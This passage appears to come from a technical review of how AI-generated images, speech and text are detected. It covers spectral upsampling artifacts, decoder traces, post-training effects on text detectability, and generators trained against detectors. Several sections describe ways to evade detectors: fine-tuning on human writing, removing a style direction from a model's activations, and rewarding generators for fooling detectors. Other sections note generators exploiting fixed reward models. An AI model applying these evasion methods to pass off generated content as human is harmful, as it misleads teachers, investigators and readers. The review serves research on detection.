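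JPEG compression in LSUN Bedroom complicates the comparison. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, found that the dataset's photographs are all JPEGs saved at a quality setting of 75, and that ADM and a latent diffusion model trained on them reproduced the compression pattern. Some of these diffusion images may therefore have passed as real because they shared that pattern with the real photographs. That can't be the whole explanation, though. For ImageNet, Corvi and colleagues found barely any compression pattern in the real photographs and none in the generated images, yet the same frozen detector caught only 3.5% of the images from ADM trained on that dataset.

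### Two traces in the frequency spectrum

The artifacts specific to GANs are easiest to see in the frequency spectrum. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low frequencies represent broad areas of light and colour, and the highest frequencies represent changes from one pixel to the next. In natural photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so fine detail accounts for very little of the total power. Researchers plot the spectrum either as a map of all frequencies and directions, where repeating patterns in the image appear as bright dots, or as a single curve averaged over directions.

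All five GANs in the bedroom comparison show a regular grid of dots on the map, and all except Diffusion-StyleGAN2 have too much power at the highest frequencies on the curve. The diffusion models mostly have too little power towards the high end and, apart from LDM, they show almost no grid.

Corvi and colleagues, however, examined 15 generators, including diffusion models, and concluded that none was free of artifacts. They usually found regular patterns in the autocorrelation even when the dots on the map were faint. Autocorrelation measures how strongly each pixel's leftover noise is related to that of pixels a fixed distance away.

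Ricker and colleagues suspected that diffusion images lack high frequencies because the loss gives the last denoising steps too little weight. To check, they tracked the spectrum of ADM's images through all 1,000 steps. It came closest to that of real photographs about ten steps before the end, and the remaining steps removed too much fine detail. Stopping early would not avoid detection, because the images are still visibly noisy then. The network's errors are also largest in these last steps. IDDPM and ADM add a small share of the likelihood bound to the loss, which gives the last steps more weight, and their images match the real spectrum better than DDPM's do.

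That is decent evidence, but it isn't a controlled test. IDDPM and ADM are later models that may differ from DDPM in other ways, and Ricker and colleagues did not train one network under both weightings. They also report a counterexample in ADM trained on ImageNet, which has too much power at high frequencies although it belongs to the same family of models and has the same kind of loss. They suggest that the number of sampling steps may be responsible, because ADM's developers used 250 steps for ImageNet and 1,000 for bedrooms. But when Ricker and colleagues used fewer steps in their own bedroom experiments, the shortage of high frequencies got worse, so this explanation is hard to accept.

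### How upsampling creates the GAN trace

The rival explanation for the GAN trace is architecture. A typical image GAN starts from a small array of numbers and doubles its width and height several times. One common way to double a row of values is to insert a zero after each one and then run a learned filter over the result. The effect on the spectrum follows from a short calculation. Let the row be $x_0, x_1, \dots$ with spectrum

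$$X(\omega)=\sum_n x_n e^{-i\omega n}$$

After the zeros go in, the value $x_n$ sits at position $2n$, so the new spectrum is

$$Y(\omega)=\sum_n x_n e^{-i\omega\cdot 2n}=X(2\omega)$$

$X$ repeats every $2\pi$, so $Y$ repeats every $\pi$. Any power the row had at frequency 0 therefore appears again at $\pi$, the highest frequency a row of pixels can carry. Images have most of their power near 0, so the unwanted copy is strong, and the learned filter has to remove it.

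Other methods remove most of the copy automatically. Nearest-neighbour upsampling fills each gap with the value beside it, which multiplies $Y$ by $1+e^{-i\omega}$. Bilinear upsampling fills each gap with the average of both neighbours, which multiplies $Y$ by $1+\cos\omega$. Both factors are zero at $\pi$, and the bilinear factor suppresses nearby frequencies more strongly.

In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) trained three GANs with identical architectures but different losses on celebrity faces: DCGAN with the original GAN loss, LSGAN with a squared-error version, and WGAN-GP with a loss based on a different distance between distributions. When the GANs upsampled by zero insertion, all three produced the same excess of high frequencies. When they kept the losses but changed only the last upsampling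 step to nearest-neighbour or bilinear, the excess disappeared in 22 of 24 runs.

They also tested a simple detector that uses three measurements from the high end of the spectrum, trained on images from the unmodified GANs. It caught between 68% and almost 100% of images from the other zero-insertion versions, but less than 0.5% from the versions with interpolation. FID didn't reflect this difference. One zero-insertion version of DCGAN had an FID of 69, better than the 88 and 85 of the matching versions with nearest-neighbour and bilinear interpolation.

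All three losses are adversarial, so the main experiment can't compare GAN training with other kinds of training. Chandrasegaran and colleagues came closer with a smaller test in the same paper, training an ordinary autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it) to reproduce photographs of faces. The rebuilt photographs again had excess high frequencies when the network upsampled by zero insertion, but not when it upsampled by interpolation. The excess therefore seems to depend on the upsampling method even when the network's task is quite different.

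Chandrasegaran and colleagues also found a confound in an earlier attempt to correct the distorted spectra. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) attributed the distortion to upsampling and proposed adding a loss term to the objective to penalise unrealistic spectra. But its published code also changed the architecture, using nearest-neighbour upsampling with several extra filters in the last step. Chandrasegaran and colleagues showed that this change could remove the excess without the loss term, so the improvement may have come mostly from the architecture.

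Removing the excess doesn't make the images undetectable, because the simple detector was frozen and used only one feature of the spectrum. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN on bedrooms three times, changing only the upsampling method, and retrained their detectors for each version. A linear classifier that used the full spectrum identified 98.2% of images correctly with nearest-neighbour upsampling, 86.0% with bilinear upsampling, and 84.2% with a still smoother method. A small neural network reached 100% on all three. Smoother upsampling makes the trace harder for a simple detector to use but leaves enough of it for a stronger detector.

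Nearest-neighbour upsampling did well in the faces experiment and worst here, probably because the two experiments measured different things. Chandrasegaran and colleagues used a curve that averages over directions, which can hide a grid of isolated dots, but a classifier that receives each frequency separately can use those dots.

Frank and colleagues also built a classifier to identify which of four GANs, if any, had produced an image. The GANs were trained on the same photographs with different losses. The classifier was right for 99.6% of bedroom images and 99.1% of face images, so each GAN leaves its own trace. But the GANs also differ in architecture, so the result doesn't show that the losses caused those traces.

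### Why training doesn't remove the trace

The filters after each upsampling step in a generator could remove the unwanted copy of the spectrum that upsampling creates. Whether they learn to do so depends on the training objective. In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) tested this without a discriminator by training a generator to reproduce ten images using only squared pixel error. When the generator upsampled by zero insertion, its outputs had too much power at the highest frequencies. Adding a loss on the logarithm of the spectrum removed this excess without any change to the architecture.

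Such flaws barely increase squared error because natural images have so little power at high frequencies. Suppose a generator completely omits a frequency band that holds 0.01% of an image's power. The resulting squared error is only 0.01% of the image's power, so training does little to correct it, even though the omission is very large on a logarithmic scale.

A GAN's generator learns from a discriminator instead, so Schwarz and colleagues also tested the discriminator on its own. They removed the generator and adjusted the pixels of fake images directly, using only the discriminator's feedback. On artificial images with two equally strong peaks, one at a low frequency and one at a high frequency, this corrected both peaks at about the same speed, but the weak frequencies between them stayed wrong. So the discriminator has trouble with weak frequencies, which in natural photographs are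 the high ones.

*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict this. In several examples, the discriminator gave the high-frequency part of an image the same rating as the whole image, but rated the low-frequency part differently. Li, Xia and colleagues concluded that discriminators rely too heavily on high frequencies. But their images were only 32 pixels wide, and the high-frequency part included a lot of visible detail. A discriminator could rely on that detail and still fail to detect weak power at the highest frequencies.

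Li and colleagues also hid the high frequencies from the discriminator during training, which improved one GAN's FID on faces by 42.5%. A developer who cares about image quality may therefore have good reason to choose an objective that leaves fine-detail artifacts uncorrected.

The opposite approach is to add a discriminator that receives only the averaged spectrum. Schwarz and colleagues trained one alongside the ordinary discriminator and measured how well a classifier could identify the generated images from their spectra. On small images of cats, accuracy fell from 88% to 62%, where 50% is chance. On StyleGAN2, a stronger GAN, it fell from 92% to 66% for dogs but only from 99% to 94% for large images of faces. FID for the dog images also worsened, from 7.4 to 12.1. Frank and colleagues tried something similar and either saw no effect or found that training collapsed.

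These experiments are direct evidence that changing the objective can change the trace when the architecture stays the same. The architecture still matters. With the extra discriminator, the classifier was 62% accurate on cat images from GANs with nearest-neighbour or bilinear upsampling, and 77% accurate on those from GANs with zero insertion.

Diffusion models are further evidence that upsampling isn't sufficient to produce a GAN-like trace. Their denoising networks also contain upsampling steps, yet four of the five diffusion models in the bedroom comparison show almost no grid. This may be because the diffusion loss compares the network's output with a target at every pixel, whereas a GAN's generator is trained only on a discriminator's score. But that can't be the full explanation, because the autoencoder trained by Chandrasegaran and colleagues also had a reference image to match, and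 its outputs still had the trace. Denoising networks also usually have connections that carry full-resolution detail past the upsampling steps, and these may matter just as much.

### The decoder in latent diffusion

Latent diffusion models separate these factors a little further, because the decoder, not the denoiser, produces the pixels. The decoder typically expands the compressed image by a factor of 4 or 8 in each direction. Upsampling by a factor $s$ turns the spectrum $X(\omega)$ into $X(s\omega)$, so copies should appear at multiples of $1/s$ cycles per pixel. Corvi and colleagues found peaks at multiples of 1/4 in two latent diffusion models with a factor of 4, and at multiples of 1/8 in one with a factor of 8.

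This pattern suggests that upsampling causes the grid. Ricker and colleagues suspected the decoder's adversarial training, but the two explanations are compatible, since upsampling could create the copies and the discriminator could fail to penalise them. Training the same decoder with and without the adversarial loss would show how much that loss contributes.

The evidence is stronger that the decoder matters more than the denoiser, at least for one kind of trace. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) studied photographs in which a latent diffusion model had replaced one region. They attributed 97.3% of the spectral change in the rest of the picture to the autoencoder and 1.6% to the denoiser. The denoiser generated no new content in those areas, so it may leave more of a trace in an image it generates entirely.

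Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, shows how specific the decoder's trace can be. The method passes an image through an autoencoder and measures how much it changes. An image that came out of the same decoder should change very little, because it already has a form that the decoder can produce. A photograph should change more. Pandey measures the change with a large pretrained vision network, which describes an image $v$ by a list of numbers $\phi(v)$. If $R(v)$ is the copy that comes back from the autoencoder, the score is

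$$s(v)=-\log\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(v),\phi(R(v)))\bigr)$$

The cosine is close to 1 when the two descriptions point in nearly the same direction, so a high score suggests a generated image.

Pandey tested this on images from four versions of Stable Diffusion. The score caught 94% to 100% of a generator's images at a 5% false-alarm rate when it used that generator's exact decoder, but only 7% to 42% when it used a nearly identical one. For one of the four, Pandey identified the matching version only after seeing the results. The near-identical decoders differ mainly in their learned weights, so neither the type of objective nor the architecture would have predicted which images this detector could catch.

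*Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) found a similar limit in trained detectors. The study trained detectors to distinguish real photographs from copies of them made by a particular autoencoder. These detectors worked well on images from generators that used that autoencoder but poorly on images from other generators.

Pandey's own trained detector generalised better. It was trained on 5,000 photographs, their autoencoder copies, and blurred versions labelled as real so that it wouldn't treat blur as a sign of generation. On the GenImage benchmark it detected an average of 87.5% of fakes from eight generators at a 5% false-alarm rate, slightly more than a detector trained on 162,000 generated images. It had learned something more general than one decoder's signature, because three of the eight generators, BigGAN, ADM and GLIDE, don't use this kind of autoencoder.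 Even if it had detected every image from the other five, it must have detected an average of at least 67% from these three to reach 87.5% overall.

That ranking depends on how the real images are prepared. On a second benchmark, Synthbuster, Pandey had to make large camera photographs the same size as the generated images. The detector trained on copies led its rival by 4.4 percentage points when Pandey shrank the photographs, but trailed by 9.7 points when he cropped them.

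*Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compared two detectors, one trained on copies of photographs made by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and the other on copies made by SRGAN, an adversarially trained network that enlarges images. Under identical training settings, the first did better on diffusion images and the second on GAN images.

The experiment shows that the two networks leave different traces, and that each trace resembles those of one family of generators. The training objective may be the reason, since both detectors started from the same photographs, but the experiment doesn't establish this because Stable Diffusion's decoder also had adversarial training and the two networks differ in design.

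Few-step generators could provide a cleaner test, because developers can retrain a diffusion model's denoiser with an adversarial loss so that it needs only a few steps, without changing the decoder. If the decoder causes most of the trace, a method like Pandey's should detect the original and retrained models about equally well. If it detected one better, the difference would come from the denoiser, but the cause could be the smaller number of steps rather than the new objective.

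### Speech

Audio generators have a similar upsampling problem. A vocoder is a network that turns a spectrogram, a compact record of which frequencies are present at each moment, into a sound wave. For a typical English speech dataset, it must expand about 86 spectrogram frames per second into 22,050 samples per second, a factor of 256. This is a much larger expansion than in an image decoder, so the same kind of repeated frequencies could well appear.

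WaveFake, a dataset that Joel Frank and Lea Schönherr released in 2021, contains recordings of one English speaker that several vocoders re-created from spectrograms. The words and the voice are the same throughout, so the vocoders' outputs can be compared directly. Most of the vocoders are GANs, including MelGAN and HiFi-GAN, but WaveGlow was trained by maximising likelihood.

Even if the speech were the same, a difference in detectability between WaveGlow and the GANs wouldn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the objective partly dictates the architecture. WaveGlow needs an invertible network to compute likelihoods, while the GANs can use networks that aren't invertible. Some of the GAN vocoders also combine their adversarial loss with a spectral loss, which compares the spectra of real and generated speech. A similar loss removed the high-frequency peak in Schwarz and colleagues'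 image experiment. A better test would be to train one of these vocoders twice on the same recordings, once with both losses and once with only the spectral loss, and then retrain the same detector on each version's output.

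## Text from the same model before and after post-training

Language models allow a cleaner test of the training objective than image or audio generators do. A base model and its post-trained version share an architecture, so the architecture can't explain any difference in how easy their text is to detect.

### The same openings, continued by both versions

Anand and colleagues took the openings of 500 human texts, 100 each from student essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces. They had the base and post-trained versions of several open models continue these openings with the same sampling settings, and kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot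 method, was the only detector that didn't show this pattern, and it also had a higher false-alarm rate on human text.

The base-model figures may be too low, because Anand and colleagues filtered out incoherent text and could have removed continuations that a detector would have caught. But Xu and colleagues generated only one continuation for each of 256 human opening sentences and got similar results. Pangram gave the base version of Llama-3-8B an average human probability of 98.8% and the instruct version 17.1%, a wider gap than GPTZero's. The pattern also held for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and for opening sentences written by AI, although scores were slightly higher with human openings.

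Prompt format is a more serious confound. In the comparison by Anand and colleagues, the base models had more human prose to imitate. They received 75 to 100 tokens of the human text to continue, while the post-trained models received a chat request that described the topic and told them to begin with roughly the first 50 tokens of that text. When the researchers gave both versions of three models the same raw text, the detection rate was still higher after post-training, by 51 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 31 for Qwen2.5-7B and 90 for Gemma-2-9B. The spread suggests that prompt format matters a lot for some models and little for others. Post-trained models also write worse when given raw text, so this control is also biased.

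Anand and colleagues also ran a test that needs no detector. For each word in a text of $N$ words, they measured $\ell_i$, the length of the longest run of words starting there that also occurs somewhere in a large collection of public text from before 2023. The average is

$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i$$

Human continuations had the highest average in all five domains, followed by base continuations and then post-trained ones. The human lead isn't surprising, since the collection may contain some of the source texts. The base models may have seen the same articles during pretraining, so memorisation could explain part of their lead over the post-trained ones. Still, the order matches the detector results and doesn't depend on what any company trained its detector to find.

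### One model at three stages

Comparing a released base model with its post-trained version doesn't show which part of post-training caused a difference in detectability. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) compared three stages of Llama-7B: the base model, the model after supervised training on example answers, and the model after reinforcement learning on a reward that approximates raters' preferences. It measured the AUROC of two detectors on two tasks.

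| Task | Detector | Base | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Answering questions | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Answering questions | GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Detection became easier at each stage with both detectors on the instruction task, but not on question answering. Each figure comes from 100 generated and 100 human texts, so an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03. The total rise on the instruction task is much too large to be noise, but the smaller changes on question answering may be noise. Those answers also mix prose with code, which Xu and Zubiaga suspect GPTZero handles poorly.

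Length probably explains part of the rise. Supervised training tripled the average output length, and reinforcement learning increased it further. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model replied with a six-word sentence, while the final model wrote a paragraph that also covered watering and sunlight. Both detectors generally did better on longer outputs, so they would have improved even if the writing style had stayed the same. The human texts for the instruction task were biomedical answers, which have little in common with everyday requests. These texts were the same at every stage, so they can't explain the trend on their own, but they make any single AUROC hard to interpret.

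The supervised stage is the most informative part of this experiment because it used likelihood training for both tasks but with examples from different sources. People on Stack Exchange wrote the question-answering examples, and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote the instruction examples. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC stayed about the same after training on the human answers and rose by 0.12 after training on the machine answers. GPTZero's AUROC rose in both cases, so the evidence is mixed. Still, the Fast-DetectGPT result fits the mathematical prediction that likelihood training makes a model's output more like its training text, and therefore more like another language model's output if that model wrote the text.

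### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning can exaggerate a taste that raters barely have. The method Xu and Zubiaga describe begins with a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. Training sets the scores so that the difference between two answers predicts how often raters prefer the first:

$$\Pr(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

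The language model then learns to maximise its average score minus a penalty, which is a constant $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the supervised model, $Q_0$. The best solution has a known form:

$$Q^*(y)\;\propto\;Q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that raters comparing two otherwise equal answers choose the one with a certain word 55% of the time. The score difference is $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of using the word by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, so a word that appeared in 5% of answers appears in 28% after training. With $\beta=0.05$, it appears in about 74%. Real training stops short of this optimum, and raters judge whole answers rather than single words. The calculation still shows how a preference too weak for any individual rater to notice can become a habit that readers recognise.

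Raters do seem to prefer certain words and formatting. In 2025, Tom Juzek and Zina Ward imitated the rating process with human participants and found that they systematically preferred versions of a text containing certain words that language models overuse. The best-known of these overused words is "delve", which has also become more common in published papers. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of votes on LMArena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. In that analysis, Rajiv Movva and colleagues found that voters strongly favour headings, lists and bold text.

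The same process reduces variety, since every answer moves toward the same favoured features. Xu and Zubiaga found that the share of distinct word sequences in the outputs for the instruction task fell from 0.42 for the base model to 0.24 after supervised training and 0.18 after reinforcement learning. Length accounts for some of this drop, because longer texts repeat more sequences. The model lost mostly variety of wording, as a measure of how similar the answers were in meaning hardly moved, at 0.06, 0.09 and 0.07.

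### Removing the style from inside the model

Anand and colleagues then tested whether the recognisable style corresponds to something identifiable inside the model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. The researchers averaged these lists over text from the base version and over text from the post-trained version, and took the normalised difference as the direction in which post-training had moved the model:

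$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{post}}-\mu_{\text{base}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{post}}-\mu_{\text{base}}\rVert}$$

While the post-trained model was writing, they removed the part of each list $x$ that lies along this direction:

$$x'=x-(v\cdot x)\,v$$

The model's weights stayed the same. Anand and colleagues estimated the direction $v$ from 25 examples, used Pangram to choose the layer whose direction worked best, and tested removing it on 500 new examples. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of 11 models (the paper's text gives eight, but its table lists seven). It fell by 36 points in Mistral-7B and by less than 10 in the other three. Removing random directions instead had almost no effect. In four models, the best of five random directions lowered Pangram's rate by at most 1.6 points.

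Pangram's figures overstate the method's effect, because the researchers used Pangram to choose the layer. In the seven models with the largest drops, the detection rate of Binoculars, which they did not use for that choice, fell by 11 to 59 points. The direction may also represent more than style. The researchers gave the two versions different prompts when estimating it, so part of it could represent being in a chat.

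The edited models still wrote useful text. A language-model judge preferred their continuations to the base models' in 95% of comparisons for relevance and 66% for fluency, though it rated the unedited post-trained models even higher. These figures are probably too favourable, because two of the five models tested were OLMo-3-7B and Tulu-3-8B, where the edit had lowered Pangram's rate by only about 6 points and so may not have changed the writing much.

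Tulu-3-8B is the most interesting failure because it was built on the same base model as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Pangram flagged at least 99% of the unedited text from each. Removing the direction lowered that rate by 73 points for Meta's version and 6 points for Tulu. The two post-training recipes therefore produced text that was equally easy to detect, but only one left a style that this method could remove. Knowing the base model and that both models were post-trained would not have predicted this difference.

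### Why a retrained detector also catches base models

Basani and Chen have evidence that text from base models can be detected. Their detector, DivEye, uses GPT-2 to compute the surprisal of each token in a text, then summarises the sequence with nine statistics. Four describe the surprisal values themselves: their mean, variance, asymmetry and frequency of extreme values. The other five describe how surprisal changes from one token to the next and how those changes vary. A small classifier based on decision trees uses the nine statistics to label the text as human or machine-written.

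After training on text from every stage of OLMo-3-7B, the DivEye detector classified the base model's text with 97% accuracy. Its accuracy was 100% on text from the versions with preference training or training in step-by-step reasoning.

This doesn't contradict the Pangram result, because Pangram is a frozen detector, whereas DivEye had trained on text from the model under test. Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) note in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* that Pangram's technical report places base-model text outside the detector's scope. So base-model text can contain traces that a commercial detector was never trained to use.

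Anand and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. This must have left one such trace in the continuations that Pangram mostly missed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the sampling settings could have checked for it, but a company that sees only the finished text can't.

DivEye's experiment can't establish that post-training made the text easier for it to detect, because the difference could be due to chance. Its accuracy on base-model text, 97.33%, would fit 146 correct answers out of 150. If base and post-trained texts were equally easy to detect, and a test on 150 of each produced four misses in total, all four would be base-model texts about one time in 16. Basani and Chen also give no false-alarm rate for this test. On MAGE, a benchmark that mixes many models and subjects, DivEye wrongly flagged about 26% of human texts, and a detector with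 that false-alarm rate would be of little use to a teacher even if it caught 97% of generated texts.

The sampling settings may also have made detection easier. The OLMo texts came from a mixture of temperatures and top-p values. Text sampled at a very low temperature tends to repeat itself, and text sampled at a very high one tends to become incoherent, so either could be easy to detect even if the model fitted human writing well. Cao and Vempala's theorem gives some reason to suspect the settings, although it has not been proved for transformers. It suggests that such a small detector should find little to distinguish human writing from the text of a well-trained model sampled without adjustment.

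A fairer test would train a detector to distinguish base-model text, sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off, from human text of the same kind and length, and report the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. It should also include base models of different sizes, because Dhingra and Pruthi found that a newer version of Pangram flagged 8 of 30 texts from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 but only 1 of 30 from the 32-billion-parameter version.

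### Sampling settings and the failure of text GANs

In 2020, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues found that excluding unlikely tokens during sampling made GPT-2's text more convincing to human readers but easier for a trained classifier to detect. Without this restriction, readers noticed the occasional absurd word, but the text contained less evidence that the classifier could use.

Later results depend heavily on the detector. Raising the temperature made the supervised detector that Smirnov tested almost useless, but DivEye still caught 94% to 100% of texts from Llama-3.1-8B at eight temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6. Basani and Chen used only 50 texts per temperature, but their results show no sign of a steady decline as temperature rises. The detectors may differ because DivEye uses how surprisal varies within a text, not just its average.

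Varying the temperature also helped settle an earlier question, whether GANs or ordinary likelihood-trained models write better text. Several groups had trained GANs to write text, which is difficult because the discriminator can't pass small corrections back through a choice between whole words, as it can through pixel values. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Massimo Caccia and colleagues compared the two kinds of model over a range of temperatures, because lowering the temperature makes a model's text more fluent but less varied. Once they accounted for this trade-off, the likelihood-trained models did better than the GANs. There was never a strong text GAN, so text offers no good counterpart to the comparison between GANs and diffusion models.

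### Fine-tuning on human writing

If likelihood training pulls a model toward its training text, then more training on human writing should undo some of what post-training did. Xu and colleagues tested this by further training the instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with plain next-token prediction. This reversed much of the drop in the detectors' human scores. The training used no detector and didn't change the architecture. Of the experiments on base and post-trained models, this one comes closest to changing the objective and the data back while keeping everything else the same.

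In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon fine-tuned ChatGPT on the collected works of individual authors and had it write in their styles. Detectors flagged 3% of the results, compared with 97% when the model had only instructions and examples in its prompt. The researchers attribute the change to the loss of stylistic quirks such as clichés. Fine-tuning therefore seems to replace the assistant's own style, which can remain when a prompt asks for an author's style.

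These tests used frozen detectors, so they can't show whether the traces disappeared or only changed. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) also retrained a detector. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 2,000 tweets and had it write new ones on 11 controversial topics. Fine-tuning lowered GPTZero's accuracy on a balanced set of human and generated tweets from 94.5% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing. For a detector retrained on each model's own tweets, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 71.6%.

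Fine-tuning removed much of the evidence that the tweets were generated, rather than just hiding it from GPTZero. Dawkins and colleagues compared human and generated tweets on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means that neither group tends to have more of a feature. GPT-4o's tweets scored +0.92 for emojis and +0.60 for length before fine-tuning, and 0.05 and 0.08 after it. Human readers' accuracy also fell from 61.2% to 53.9%.

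Some of the remaining 71.6% may come from the choice of tweets. The model was trained on tweets about random topics, but the human tweets in the test all concerned political controversies, which may attract more hashtags. The fine-tuned model used fewer hashtags than the people in the test, with a score of −0.29. A retrained detector could use that difference, though it reflects a mismatch between two sets of human tweets more than a flaw in the generator.

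An accuracy of 71.6% on single tweets would be enough to expose an account that posted many generated tweets. If the detector is equally accurate on human and generated tweets and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 tweets would be right about 99% of the time. Errors on posts from one account aren't independent, so in practice it would take more than 25 tweets. Accuracy is also low partly because tweets are short, and the same fine-tuning might not disguise a long essay as well.

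An investigator would rarely have the private model that wrote the posts, so Dawkins and colleagues also trained detectors on text from related models. They tested these detectors on tweets from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 examples. A detector trained on GPT-4o's ordinary output was only 50.5% accurate. One trained on output from a sibling model, fine-tuned on 800 tweets, reached 69.4%, close to the 71.9% that the same kind of detector achieved with samples from the exact model. For a small Llama model, training on a sibling's output lowered accuracy more, from 86.4% to 78.2%. The researchers consider detectors trained this way too fragile to rely on. Still, for these tweets, knowing what human writing the model had learned from was more useful than knowing which assistant it had started as.

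## Generators trained against a detector

Fine-tuning on human writing made text harder to detect even though the training didn't use a detector. Detector-in-the-loop training targets detectability directly by rewarding the generator when an existing detector rates its output as more likely to be real. The detector normally stays fixed, whereas a GAN's discriminator keeps training on the generator's newest outputs.

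### Fixed and moving targets

The formula for preference training also applies here. Let $Q_0$ be the original generator, and suppose the fixed detector is the best possible one for separating its outputs from real data, $P$. If the reward is the detector's log-odds that an item is real, $\log(P(x)/Q_0(x))$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from $Q_0$, training leads to

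$$Q^*(x)\;\propto\;Q_0(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q_0(x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$ this is exactly $P$, so no detector could do better than guessing. With a weaker penalty, the generator overshoots. Suppose contractions such as "don't" appear in 50% of human texts and 20% of generated ones, and the texts are otherwise alike. Training raises the generator's rate to 50% with $\beta=1$ and to 80% with $\beta=0.5$.

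The total variation distance is then 0.3, the same as before training. The frozen detector still classifies text without contractions as machine-written, so its AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.35, which is worse than chance. A detector retrained on the new outputs would instead classify text with contractions as machine-written, and its AUROC would return to 0.65. A GAN's discriminator would make the same correction during training, so the generator would no longer be rewarded for overusing contractions.

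Real detectors also ignore many features, and the penalty tends to keep artifacts in those features as they were in the original generator.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared fixed and co-trained discriminators. The study trained a student language model to imitate a teacher model's answers, with the teacher's text in place of real data. With a fixed discriminator, the student began to exploit the reward after about 300 training steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. The study did not test how detectable the answers were, but the student's exploitation of the fixed discriminator is the kind of failure the formula predicts.

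*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that, in co-training, the discriminator's reward depends on which student outputs it trained on, and adds persistent comparisons to stabilise the reward.

Image generators exploit fixed rewards too. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested rewards for visual appeal and for matching the prompt, and found that in every setting the generator learned to produce unrealistic artifacts that scored highly. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) retrains the reward model when generated images score higher on average than the reference images they are supposed to resemble, so that it learns to tell the two apart. In one version, human evaluators preferred the resulting images to the original generator's for aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons. But the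 reference images came from another image generator, Qwen-Image, so this training moves outputs toward Qwen-Image's, which may be no harder to tell from photographs than the original generator's.

### RealGen

*RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed image experiment that uses detectors as the reward. It trained FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model with downloadable weights, by rewarding it for passing two fixed detectors. Forensic-Chat, a language model that accepts images, checks for visible flaws such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural background blur. OmniAID responds mainly to low-level traces, meaning odd frequencies and noise patterns that a viewer wouldn't notice. A third reward kept the images faithful to their prompts. *RealGen* also trained a language model to rewrite users' prompts, for instance by adding details and imperfections.

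They then tested the images on the two reward detectors and two held-out judges, Effort (a detector of low-level traces) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (told to look for visible artifacts). The table gives the average probability, in percent, that each assigned to an image being real.

| Detector | Looks for | Used as reward | FLUX.1-dev | RealGen | RealGen with prompt rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | Visible flaws | Yes | 40.91 | 70.59 | 80.84 |
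| GPT-5 | Visible flaws | No | 43.03 | 92.79 | 96.73 |
| OmniAID | Low-level traces | Yes | 21.32 | 37.85 | 47.20 |
| Effort | Low-level traces | No | 14.85 | 31.71 | 38.35 |

Without prompt rewriting, the score rose by 16.5 points on OmniAID, the detector used in training, and by 16.9 on Effort, which was held out. Effort's score should have risen much less if the generator had only learned OmniAID's peculiarities. Ye and colleagues conclude that RealGen learned a general kind of realism. That seems right for visible flaws, but the evidence is weaker for low-level traces, because two detectors can miss the same ones.

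GPT-5 found almost nothing wrong with the images, but Effort rated the same images, on average, as about twice as likely to be fake as real. The gap between scores is even wider for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, which got 75.63 from Forensic-Chat and 5.70 from Effort. An image can apparently look convincing and still contain plenty of evidence that a model made it.

GPT-5 also judged generated images against real photographs, picking RealGen's as more realistic 50.15% of the time with prompt rewriting and FLUX.1-dev's 12.61% of the time. The GPT-5 scores in the table come from the same model, so this result isn't independent confirmation.

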